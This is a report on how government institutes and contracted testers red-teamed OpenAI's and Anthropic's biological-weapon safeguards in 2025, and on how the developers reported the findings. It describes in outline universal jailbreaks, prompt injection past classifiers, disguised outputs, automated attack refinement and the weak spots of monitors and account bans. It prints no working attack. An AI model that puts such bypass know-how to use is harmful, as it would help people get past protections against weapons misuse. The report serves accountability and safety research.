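# Outside red-team findings in AI developers' safeguards documentation: what government institutes and contracted testers found, and how it was reported

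## Safeguards, universal jailbreaks and the outside testers

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. In artificial intelligence, it includes testing the safeguards meant to stop developers' most capable models from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) do much of this testing with their own staff, and also let outsiders test the safeguards. Some outsiders work for governments, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are companies, non-profits or individual experts whom the developer engages.

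The public learns what outside testers found mostly from documents that developers write about their own products. Developers often report in a sentence or two that testers found some number of attacks and that the attacks have been patched. How informative such a report is depends on what the testers attacked, what access they had, and what happened between the discovery and the claimed fix.

### The layers of a safeguard system

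Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help with one step in producing a dangerous pathogen. The first safeguard is refusal training. Before release, the developer trains the model on examples of prohibited requests so that it declines them, which is usually enough to stop a plainly worded request. But refusal is a learned tendency that training has to balance against helpfulness, and some ways of presenting a request lead the model to help when it should refuse.

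Classifiers, also called monitors, are separate systems that read the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flag or block harmful content. An input classifier can stop a harmful question about a pathogen before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. A developer can also chain classifiers, so that one that uses little compute checks all traffic and a slower, more capable one checks whatever the first flags. Running the second on all traffic would take too much compute, and using the first alone would block many legitimate questions from biology students.

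Account enforcement works on a longer timescale. The developer reviews the flags that accumulate against a user and may ban the account. A ban can't take back an answer the user already has, but it can end a project that needs more answers. Bans are less effective when users can easily open new accounts. If the developer exempts a red team's account from bans, the team's results cover refusal training and the classifiers but not enforcement.

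The dedicated defences cover only some kinds of harmful request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the UK AISI red team, said his team needed about five hours to break one model on a narrow category of biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. He attributed the difference to companies deliberately investing in protecting a subset of topics. That would explain why a model can look robust in its developer's documents while people on social media post offensive output from it within days of release. The investment also seems to matter more than how capable the model is. In data from a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

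All of this depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Attackers who have the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove the refusal training and run the model without the classifiers. Davies reported much less progress in this case.

### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many different prohibited requests without the attacker having to redesign it for each. Davies defined universal jailbreaks by the harmful processes they make possible, those "that require many model interactions", and contrasted them with a one-off in which a model says something toxic. "Universal" describes the range of requests, so a method can be universal for biological questions on one product and fail on cyber questions or on another company's model.

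Developers treat the universal jailbreak as the main threat because serious misuse requires many answers. Someone trying to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would need a long run of accurate answers over weeks, including answers to follow-up questions when a step failed. Suppose the project needs 50 prohibited answers. If each one requires its own attack and each attack takes an hour to devise, the attacker must do 50 hours of specialised work, and each failed attempt gives a classifier another chance to flag the account. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker needs only one method for all 50 answers, and may not have to find it themselves if someone else has published it. In one of the tests that Davies described, a public attack that his team already knew got past a model's safeguards in about ten minutes.

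The argument assumes an attacker who needs guidance throughout, but a trained biologist stuck on a single step might need only one answer. It probably also fits biology better than cyber misuse, where one working piece of code can do damage by itself. And a jailbreak can be dangerous without being fully universal, since one that works on most questions in a domain, or one time in three, may be enough for a patient user.

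Testers often measure the strength of safeguards by how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. Davies described real improvement between two models released six months apart, with the time rising from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. He also called the metric "pretty rough". There is no obvious way to convert a practised government team's hours into those a novice or a hostile state would need. His figures also varied by provider, from around 30 minutes to around five hours for models current at the time. By then, his team had broken every model it had tried to test.

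### The two government institutes

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported in 2026, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that the institute had £360 million in government backing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced a further £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards.

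According to the same report in The Indian Express, the institute has no regulatory authority, its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, and it keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary on both sides. That was still the British position on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

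CAISI is smaller and much less settled. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Since then, its mandate has included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the center had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to provide one the following month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

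By November 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Earlier documents call the center CAISI. An Associated Press (AP) story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center had lost two directors since April, one of them within days of his hiring, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring the center more prominence and money.

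The story also said that the center had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. This matters more to anyone trying to check a developer's account, because until the center resumes publishing, outsiders learn about the American government's testing mainly from the companies whose models it tested.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement of those three, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements provide for testing before and after release, including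 in classified settings, and NIST said one of their purposes was "driving voluntary product improvements".

Testing is voluntary in both the UK and the US, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block a release. A developer that receives a bad result from either institute may delay the model, fix the problem, or release it anyway. In May 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a mandatory review before release. The White House instead finalised a voluntary testing framework that August and had not published the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

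### Contracted red teams

The other outside testers are contracted red teams, which are private companies, non-profits or groups of experts that a developer engages to test its safeguards. Some are security firms that specialise in attacking AI systems. Others know the subject matter, such as biosecurity, and can judge whether the text an attack extracts would help anyone, which a jailbreak specialist may not be able to do.

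Contracted testers differ from the institutes mainly in who sets the terms. The developer picks the contractor, pays it, decides which product and which risks are in scope, and usually has a say in what the contractor may publish. A firm that wants the next contract has a reason not to embarrass the client, but it also has a reason to find problems, since a client has little reason to rehire a red team that finds nothing. The commercial pressure therefore affects what becomes public more than how hard the testers try. The institutes answer to governments and can share what they learn with security agencies, whether or not it is made public.

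This contrast is limited. The institutes' access also depends on the developers' continued goodwill, and when an institute keeps its results private, outside readers can't check its work much more easily than that of a contractor bound by a confidentiality clause.

### What the testers have to work with

Two forms of special access come up repeatedly in accounts of these tests, and they answer different questions.

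A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training. Testers use it to measure what the model is capable of, such as whether it knows enough virology to be dangerous. NIST confirmed in its announcement that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose. The results show how dangerous the model could be without safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work. A count of government evaluations, such as CAISI's 40, may combine these capability tests with tests of the safeguards themselves.

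Grey-box access means access to some internals that an ordinary user lacks, such as the text of the policy that a classifier enforces, the label it assigns to each message, or a monitor's written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details". A tester who can see why an attempt failed will improve the next one faster than an attacker who can't, so developers can fairly object that a jailbreak found this way overstates the danger from ordinary users. But a test lasts days or weeks, while the attackers who matter most can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Grey-box access partly makes up for the tester's shorter time.

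### Where the results appear

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. It covers everything from coding skill to political bias, and outside testing of the safeguards normally gets a short passage in the part on biological or cyber risk. A safeguards report is a separate document in which the developer argues that its safeguards are sufficient for a given level of risk. Its narrower subject leaves more room for outside tests, which the developer uses as evidence for its argument.

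Developers write their own safeguards documentation and choose which outside findings to include and how to word them, although new legal duties to report outside testing limit this choice for some companies. Testers sometimes publish their own accounts, and developers and institutes have also published blog posts about working together.

### The path of a finding

A finding should pass through five steps between when a tester breaks a safeguard and when a reader learns that the problem is gone.

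1. The tester finds an attack and works out how far it reaches, whether to a single question or to a whole range of prohibited ones.
2. The tester reports it to the developer in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
3. The developer reproduces the attack on its own systems. This confirms that the finding is real and shows which layer failed.
4. The developer fixes it, for example by training the model further or by updating a classifier. "Patched" and "mitigated", the usual words in system cards, mean that the developer says the reported attack no longer works.
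5. Someone retests. The original finder, or another party, tries to make the attack or a variant of it work against the repaired system.

The public normally sees the first step, the finding, as a number or an adjective, and the fourth, the fix, as a single word. The best-known case is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for which UK AISI found seven attacks in 2025. The report to the developer is implied, while reproduction and retesting mostly go unmentioned. The testers' own descriptions also tend to stop at the fix. Davies summed up his team's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "finding, reporting, working together to fix a number of attacks". He told the New York Times that after a report, "They try to fix it, report something back to us". Hearing from the developer that an attack has been fixed is useful to the tester, but it does not replace a retest.

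Developers have good reason to keep part of this path private, since a full description of an attack would let others use it. But for the fifth step, a developer could publish who retested, for how long, and whether any variant got through, without revealing anything about the method. Those facts matter because a developer could truthfully write "patched" even if the fix blocks only the exact attack in the report and a slightly different one still exploits the same weakness.

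## Government tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks on a remote computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, that means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company applied the label as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition.

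The label made working safeguards a condition of release. OpenAI's Keren Gu wrote in a launch thread, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025), that the company's preparedness work had until then consisted of analysing capabilities and planning safeguards. Starting with ChatGPT agent, outsiders' attempts to break the safeguards became part of the case for release.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on research that could serve either medicine or a weapon. It also added two monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. In OpenAI's own tests, the model alone responded safely to about 88% of a set of hard prompts written by specialist red-teamers, and the reasoning monitor caught about 84% of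 the dangerous content in another deliberately difficult set. These figures can't be combined into an overall failure rate, because the test sets differ and an attacker looks for a method that gets past both the model's refusals and the monitors.

OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, and the government testers were looking for exactly those.

### The seven attacks on ChatGPT agent

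OpenAI covered the government tests in one paragraph of the system card. The company gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to prototypes so they could attack the models and monitors using biological queries that OpenAI supplied. UK AISI also had grey-box access, which let it see OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' written reasoning. The first tests used o3, a model OpenAI had released in April, with an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, the testers found seven universal attacks that later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing.

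UK AISI probably found all seven universal attacks, but OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that "they identified a total of 7 universal attacks", and "they" could mean both institutes or UK AISI alone. The paragraph first mentions both CAISI and UK AISI. It then describes UK AISI's extra access, where "them" clearly means UK AISI, and ends by praising UK AISI's investigations as thorough and instructive, without mentioning CAISI again. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, published the day after the launch, attributes all seven to UK AISI, and OpenAI's later description of the project is consistent with that reading. But OpenAI didn't state outright that CAISI had no part in the seven.

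OpenAI reported no results from CAISI. It said that the American center had access, and for what purpose, but not how long the center tested or whether it got past any safeguards. CAISI might have tested the biological safeguards thoroughly and found nothing, contributed to the seven attacks, or barely tested them. OpenAI's paragraph is consistent with all three. Gu's thread doesn't settle the question, since she wrote only that OpenAI had given both institutes access for red-teaming with targeted queries.

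The count of seven also includes only attacks that were universal and that somebody later reproduced on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks had worked on o3 but failed on ChatGPT agent, how many narrower ones the testers found, or who reproduced the seven. Because OpenAI supplied the queries, "universal" presumably means that an attack worked across OpenAI's own selection of dangerous questions. A developer has sensible reasons to supply the queries, since a fixed set lets it compare one round with the next and the questions themselves may be too sensitive to circulate widely. But the tests would have missed an attack that worked only on a topic outside that selection.

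#### Whether anyone outside had retested by launch

Four rounds of "iteration and patching" imply some retesting. If OpenAI patched the system after each round, testers in the next round were attacking a system that already contained those patches, and would probably have noticed if an old attack still worked. This is better than a single test followed by a private fix, and it gives some reason to believe that the earlier patches had an effect.

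The institutes' reported testing did not cover the version OpenAI released. In the system card, published on launch day, OpenAI wrote that it "will share our updated system with them for further testing", so by its own account the institutes had not yet received that system. They may have checked individual fixes before launch, but OpenAI reported no such check. Transformer reported that OpenAI had patched all seven attacks before release, which is a fair summary of OpenAI's claim but does not show that UK AISI had confirmed the patches.

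The missing retest affects OpenAI's wider argument. The company accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It judged the risk acceptable mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who searched for them might lose their accounts, and it expected to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them quickly. To do this, it had set up a bug bounty that invites selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks, and a team to assess and fix reported jailbreaks.

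UK AISI's work could have supplied evidence on the first of these reasons, but OpenAI published no measure of the testers' effort. OpenAI later said the institute began testing in May, so the four rounds took at most about eleven weeks. It has not been made public how many people worked on them or for how many hours. If the seventh attack took far longer to find than the first, that would be good evidence that the safeguards were improving, but outsiders can't tell how long it took.

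Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's precautions but wrote in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* that it was hard to verify how effective or "real" such efforts were. That seems true of the government tests, although they were evidently serious enough to find seven universal attacks.

### GPT-5 and an attack still open at release

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August, and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High capability in the same domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a similar passage on government testing, with fewer numbers. CAISI had early access under a newly signed, updated agreement. According to OpenAI, both institutes evaluated the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as its safeguards. In the July card, OpenAI had reported only that CAISI had been given access for such tests. But OpenAI again gave no CAISI results on either the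 model's capabilities or its safeguards.

UK AISI again had grey-box access, this time to prototypes of the safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, the biological content policy and the monitors' reasoning. It found "multiple" jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusal training without making its answers worse. These are more useful to an attacker than jailbreaks that succeed only by confusing the model, which produce answers of little use. In most of the cases UK AISI found, OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content. OpenAI described the content as produced "to the user" and "subsequently flagged", which leaves unclear whether a user would have seen any of it before the monitor intervened.

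One jailbreak got past every layer. OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched", so the company had not finished fixing it on the day of release. OpenAI didn't call this jailbreak universal, and it may not have worked as broadly as the seven in July. OpenAI also didn't say how long UK AISI had needed to find it or when the fix would be ready, and the passage contains no figure other than the count of one. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI gave hours for the work of contracted testers, such as the 80 hours that the research organisation FAR.AI spent on the model.

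The attack that evaded GPT-5's monitors may also have worked on ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitoring models, if it could overcome the agent's refusal training. Because the two systems shared these models, OpenAI did not test them again for GPT-5 and reprinted the July results. The agent had been on sale for three weeks by then. OpenAI didn't say whether it or UK AISI had tried the attack on the agent, or whether UK AISI had by then repeated the seven earlier attacks against the patched system.

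OpenAI defended releasing GPT-5 anyway by arguing that an ordinary attacker could hardly have developed the jailbreak unnoticed, because creating it would have set off numerous flags, sent the account for review and eventually led to a ban. Some evidence suggests that this part of the system works. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI passed two days of red-team traffic to its enforcement staff, and the process identified every active red-teamer for review and a ban.

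That was an easy case, though, because red-teamers ask many prohibited questions and these had no reason to hide. A determined attacker could spread the work over several accounts, a tactic OpenAI itself listed among the weaknesses its enforcement had to address. The argument also applies only to developing an attack. Someone who got the finished jailbreak from another person would not trigger the flags its inventor had triggered, although using it repeatedly might trigger others.

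Bans are also harder to apply to GPT-5 than to ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 was the first High-capability model that OpenAI offered through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. OpenAI can identify the company that holds an API account but may not know which of that company's customers sent a request. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and introduced an optional identifier for end users. It said it might withdraw a developer's access if harmful requests continued and the developer refused to use the identifier.

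In its discussion of the remaining risks, OpenAI repeated its July statement that someone might discover "previously unknown" universal jailbreaks after release. It did not return there to the jailbreak it already knew about, so anyone who read only the conclusion of the safety argument would have missed it.

### OpenAI's account of September 2025

On 12 September, five weeks after GPT-5's release, OpenAI published a fuller description of the collaboration, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Anthropic published an account of its own collaboration the same day. OpenAI's account describes the work on the two products as one continuous project. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May and continued through both releases. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested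 them again. OpenAI also built special configurations for the testers based on their earlier findings.

UK AISI had more access than OpenAI had described in either system card. Besides the prototypes, the policy guidance and the monitors' reasoning, it had helpful-only versions of the models. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards during testing so that the institute could examine one component at a time, and it disabled the system that bans accounts.

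OpenAI pointed out that a malicious user would have had none of these advantages. But because bans were switched off, the tests gave no direct evidence of how quickly enforcement would have stopped such a user. OpenAI inferred from the number of flags, which it didn't publish, that it would probably have caught them.

UK AISI produced "more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports". OpenAI assessed each report and decided how to deal with it. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how the software enforced OpenAI's policy, and some to further training of the classifiers. UK AISI had found one group of universal jailbreaks against the monitors through manual and automated work, and OpenAI used these to measure and improve the monitors. Another group of problems came from the product's configuration, which in places allowed harmful content in or out without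 moderation. The institute could find these only by testing the complete product rather than the model alone.

OpenAI gave examples of what some of the reports led to, and said it had made a range of improvements to fix the configuration problems. It did not say that it had fixed everything reported. The post also gives no update on the jailbreak that OpenAI had been patching in August, though the patch may well have been finished by September.

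#### UK AISI's judgement

OpenAI attributes the most favourable finding in its post to UK AISI. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards of the full moderation system had been "substantially strengthened" during the project. Towards the end, finding universal attacks that evaded the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of flags.

This is real evidence of improvement, because UK AISI attacked successive versions of the same safeguards over several months, with unusually good access, and so was better placed than anyone else outside OpenAI to notice a change. But UK AISI judged only that the safeguards had improved, not that they were adequate. The description of the final stage also implies that the testers could still find universal attacks against the complete system with more effort, though how much more is unclear. The time needed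 to find a universal jailbreak, a rough measure that UK AISI's red-team leader has used in public, would have given readers some idea, but OpenAI published no times for the institute's work. It did mention more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, but this was additional work by other testers inside and outside the company.

The UK AI Security Institute published a short post on the same day, calling the collaboration successful and referring readers to the companies' posts for the details. The institute did not give a count of vulnerabilities, repeat the view that OpenAI had attributed to it, or say whether the fixes worked. It probably would not have referred readers to OpenAI's post if it thought the post misrepresented its opinion. But the referral is weaker evidence of that opinion than a direct statement would be, because readers can't see what the institute's staff would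 have added or how they would have qualified it.

### Why "seven" and "more than a dozen" can both be true

The figures in the July card and the September post count different things over different periods, so the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI at first understated the findings. The July figure counts universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, up to that product's launch. The September figure counts vulnerability reports on the safeguards of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from May until August, including configuration problems that may not have been jailbreaks.

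The breakdown of UK AISI's reports by subject is not public, and the reports may not match the seven attacks one to one, since one report can describe several related attacks and one attack can exploit several weaknesses. Subtracting seven from the total number of reports therefore does not show that UK AISI found six or more new problems after July.

UK AISI's director gave a larger figure in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), writing that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. This supports OpenAI's account that the testing found many problems, some of them universal. But the figure covers both companies and the whole year, so it can't be used to check either of OpenAI's figures. Beaumont also wrote that the institute had helped to fix vulnerabilities, without saying how many or whether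 it had retested them.

These counts do not measure how secure the products were at the end of testing. A high count may mean weak safeguards or thorough testers with good access. It would be more useful to buyers and regulators to know how many of the reported attacks, or close variants, still worked on the released version, but neither OpenAI nor UK AISI published that number.

### CAISI's two security flaws in ChatGPT agent

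The one detailed CAISI finding that OpenAI published concerns attacks on users of ChatGPT agent, not whether the agent would help someone make a biological weapon. In July, CAISI examined whether an outsider could turn the agent against its user and found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

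CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then found a way past them and built a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. That rate is high for this kind of attack, since an attacker can try it on many users. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the problem immediately and the company fixed it within one business day.

CAISI probably found the flaws after release. OpenAI wrote that early access had helped the team understand how the system was built, that the team "later red-teamed the released system", and that it identified the flaws "in ongoing probing". OpenAI did not date the discovery, but it placed the collaboration in July and the product came out on July 17, so the product had probably been on sale with the flaws for up to two weeks when CAISI found them. OpenAI published the system card on launch day, so it could not have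 reported a later discovery there, and the public learned of the discovery eight weeks after launch. Early access therefore seems to have helped CAISI find the flaws without preventing the release of a vulnerable product.

OpenAI's quick repair counts in its favour, and its account gives a success rate and a time instead of just saying "patched". Both figures come from OpenAI, however, and the company didn't say whether CAISI had tried the attack again after the fix. The American government's statement doesn't confirm either figure. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), released on 25 September, credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies. It doesn't name ChatGPT agent or give any findings, and it refers readers to the companies' blog posts.

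Because only one primary account is available, mistakes in retelling it are easy to make and hard for readers to notice. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's engineers initially believed the vulnerabilities were unexploitable, but OpenAI's post attributed that belief to CAISI. The difference matters when judging OpenAI because CyberScoop's version suggests that the company knew of the flaws and dismissed them, whereas OpenAI described government testers who doubted their own discovery and kept working on it.

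## Government tests of Anthropic's safeguards

In May 2025, two months before OpenAI reached the same stage, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company's policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was such a model.

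CAISI and UK AISI both tested the new protections. Anthropic published its main account of their findings on 12 September 2025, almost four months after the launch.

### What the classifiers cover

Most of the reported findings concern Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic runs alongside the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff first write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, permissible uses that touch on the same subjects as the prohibited ones, and clearly permissible uses. They use it to generate artificial questions and answers of each kind, then train language models on these examples to block the harmful exchanges and allow the rest. The middle group probably matters most for ordinary users, because a classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk would block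 many legitimate questions about microbiology.

At launch, the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the other weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop what it called highly effective universal jailbreaks, which yield detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain, and not to stop someone from extracting a single widely available fact. Government findings about these classifiers are therefore not evidence about cyber misuse or the many other requests that Claude is trained to refuse.

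### What the testers had and what they found

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), each institute evaluated several versions of the classifiers before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They found weaknesses both before and after deployment. The work began as consultations and grew into continuing access, with daily contact at critical times.

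Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of safeguards not yet in use, and versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. A tester can compare a jailbroken answer with the unprotected model's answer to judge how much of the dangerous content the jailbreak recovered. The company also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, its safeguards reports and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

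Anthropic did not report that any part of the system withstood attacks by testers with this much access. Such a result would have been good evidence of that part's strength.

It gave five examples of what the government testers found or built:

- They got past early versions of the classifiers by prompt injection, a general name for text that misleads an AI system about what it should do.
- They developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed.
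- They found that the classifiers could overlook harmful content in disguise.
- They found further universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's particular defences.
- They built an automated system that improves attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

If these examples don't overlap, the testers found at least four universal jailbreaks, since Anthropic used the plural for the tailored ones. The company gave no total. It also didn't say which institute found what, how many hours any attack took, or which attacks worked on a product then on sale. The short statements that the AI Security Institute and NIST published that month don't include these details either.

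### What each response commits Anthropic to

Anthropic described its responses to these findings in different words, and some of them commit it to much more than others.

Anthropic wrote "We have patched these vulnerabilities" only about the prompt injection weaknesses. Anyone with the original reports could test this claim by trying the attacks again. The institutes could have done this because they had access to later versions, but Anthropic didn't mention a retest. The claim also concerns early classifiers, some of which may never have guarded a public product.

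How much a patch covers depends on how the developer makes it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak and the classifier is trained on all of them. To test it, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

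This is decent evidence that Anthropic's patches can stop more than the exact attacks reported to it. But the later prompts came from the same exercise as the earlier ones, and presumably from many of the same people, so they were probably similar. Anthropic acknowledged that some sophisticated attacks would bypass such patches entirely and need a different kind of defence.

The universal jailbreak that escaped standard detection seems to have been one of these. Anthropic wrote that "rather than simply patching this individual exploit", it had fundamentally restructured its safeguard architecture "to address the underlying vulnerability class". That is a more ambitious aim than a patch, but Anthropic didn't say that the original jailbreak or related ones had stopped working, or when the new architecture went into service.

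In its May report, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that new defence techniques or architectural changes would take weeks to months. If the testers found this jailbreak after release, the product may have been exposed for weeks or months while Anthropic fixed it, unless Anthropic temporarily blocked the attack in some way it didn't mention.

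Anthropic made its weakest commitment on the jailbreak from the automated system. The testers had produced it "recently", and Anthropic wrote only that "we are using [it] to improve our safeguards". So on 12 September, government testers had an effective universal jailbreak that Anthropic had not claimed to have blocked, and the company gave no date for a fix. The danger to the public was probably small while only the testers and Anthropic knew the method. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing an unresolved case.

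The same jailbreak is relevant to the safety argument Anthropic had made in May. Anthropic wrote that intensive red-teaming had found very few highly effective universal jailbreaks and that "all have appeared to degrade model capabilities". It supported the second claim with a trial in which 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology each had to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model and a jailbreak written by an expert red-teamer. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

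The trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that the result would hold for other jailbreaks. In September the company called the testers' new jailbreak "effective" but didn't publish a comparable measurement. If "effective" meant that the answers kept most of their detail and accuracy, the May argument was weaker in September than at launch.

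Anthropic had also promised in May to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument. It's unclear whether this jailbreak, known only to governments, would count, because the listed changes to watch for include the public availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic reported improvements for the remaining two examples. It described those prompted by the tailored jailbreaks as "targeted", which doesn't imply that the jailbreaks had stopped working. It made a much bolder claim about disguised content, saying that its detection systems could now block such content "regardless of encoding method". No finite set of tests could establish that. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its earlier classifiers had remained vulnerable to disguised outputs. This doesn't strictly contradict the September claim,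 since some ways of disguising text might not count as encoding, but it suggests that readers should have taken the claim loosely.

### What Anthropic published at launch

Anthropic did not attribute any of the five findings to a government in its May safeguards report. It wrote that internal teams and "external partners" had tested release candidates, but did not name CAISI or UK AISI in the public version. It did name the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which had advised on the threats.

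Anthropic said that its bug bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had effective remediations "available" for all of them. This is a weaker claim than saying the jailbreaks had been patched, because a remediation can be available without having been deployed. Anthropic was more precise about its own automated tests. For example, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked against an early version, compared with 93.1% for a previous system. The company gave no such figures for the external partners' tests of the release candidate.

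Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that both institutes tested Opus 4 before release, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. The passage on these third-party assessments gives no results and doesn't mention safeguards. Earlier in the card, Anthropic wrote that its collaboration with outside experts and government partners "will help validate our security measures". According to Anthropic's September account, the institutes had already been attacking the classifiers before the model's release, but someone reading the card in May could reasonably have concluded that government testing of the safeguards was still to come.

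Anthropic can't be said to have withheld all five findings. It gave no dates for them in September, but the testers must have made some of them after launch. Others may be among the "small number" that it reported in May without naming the finders. The company had a good reason not to describe weaknesses that it was still fixing. But it could have said, without helping an attacker, that two governments had tested the classifiers and whether they had found a universal jailbreak. On its own launch day two months later, OpenAI gave a count of UK AISI's attacks.

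Anthropic revised the Opus 4 card on 16 July and 2 September without adding the government findings. It listed the changes as a new footnote, minor formatting and corrected figures for a coding test. It published the findings elsewhere ten days after the second revision.

In August Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and decided that it wasn't enough of an improvement in capability over Opus 4 to require a new round of evaluations under the company's policy. Its staff ran a shortened version of the usual safeguards evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*. The institutes' tests of the classifiers on Opus 4.1 are more valuable as a result, and it is more of a loss that Anthropic didn't publish separate results for that model.

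### The cards of late 2025

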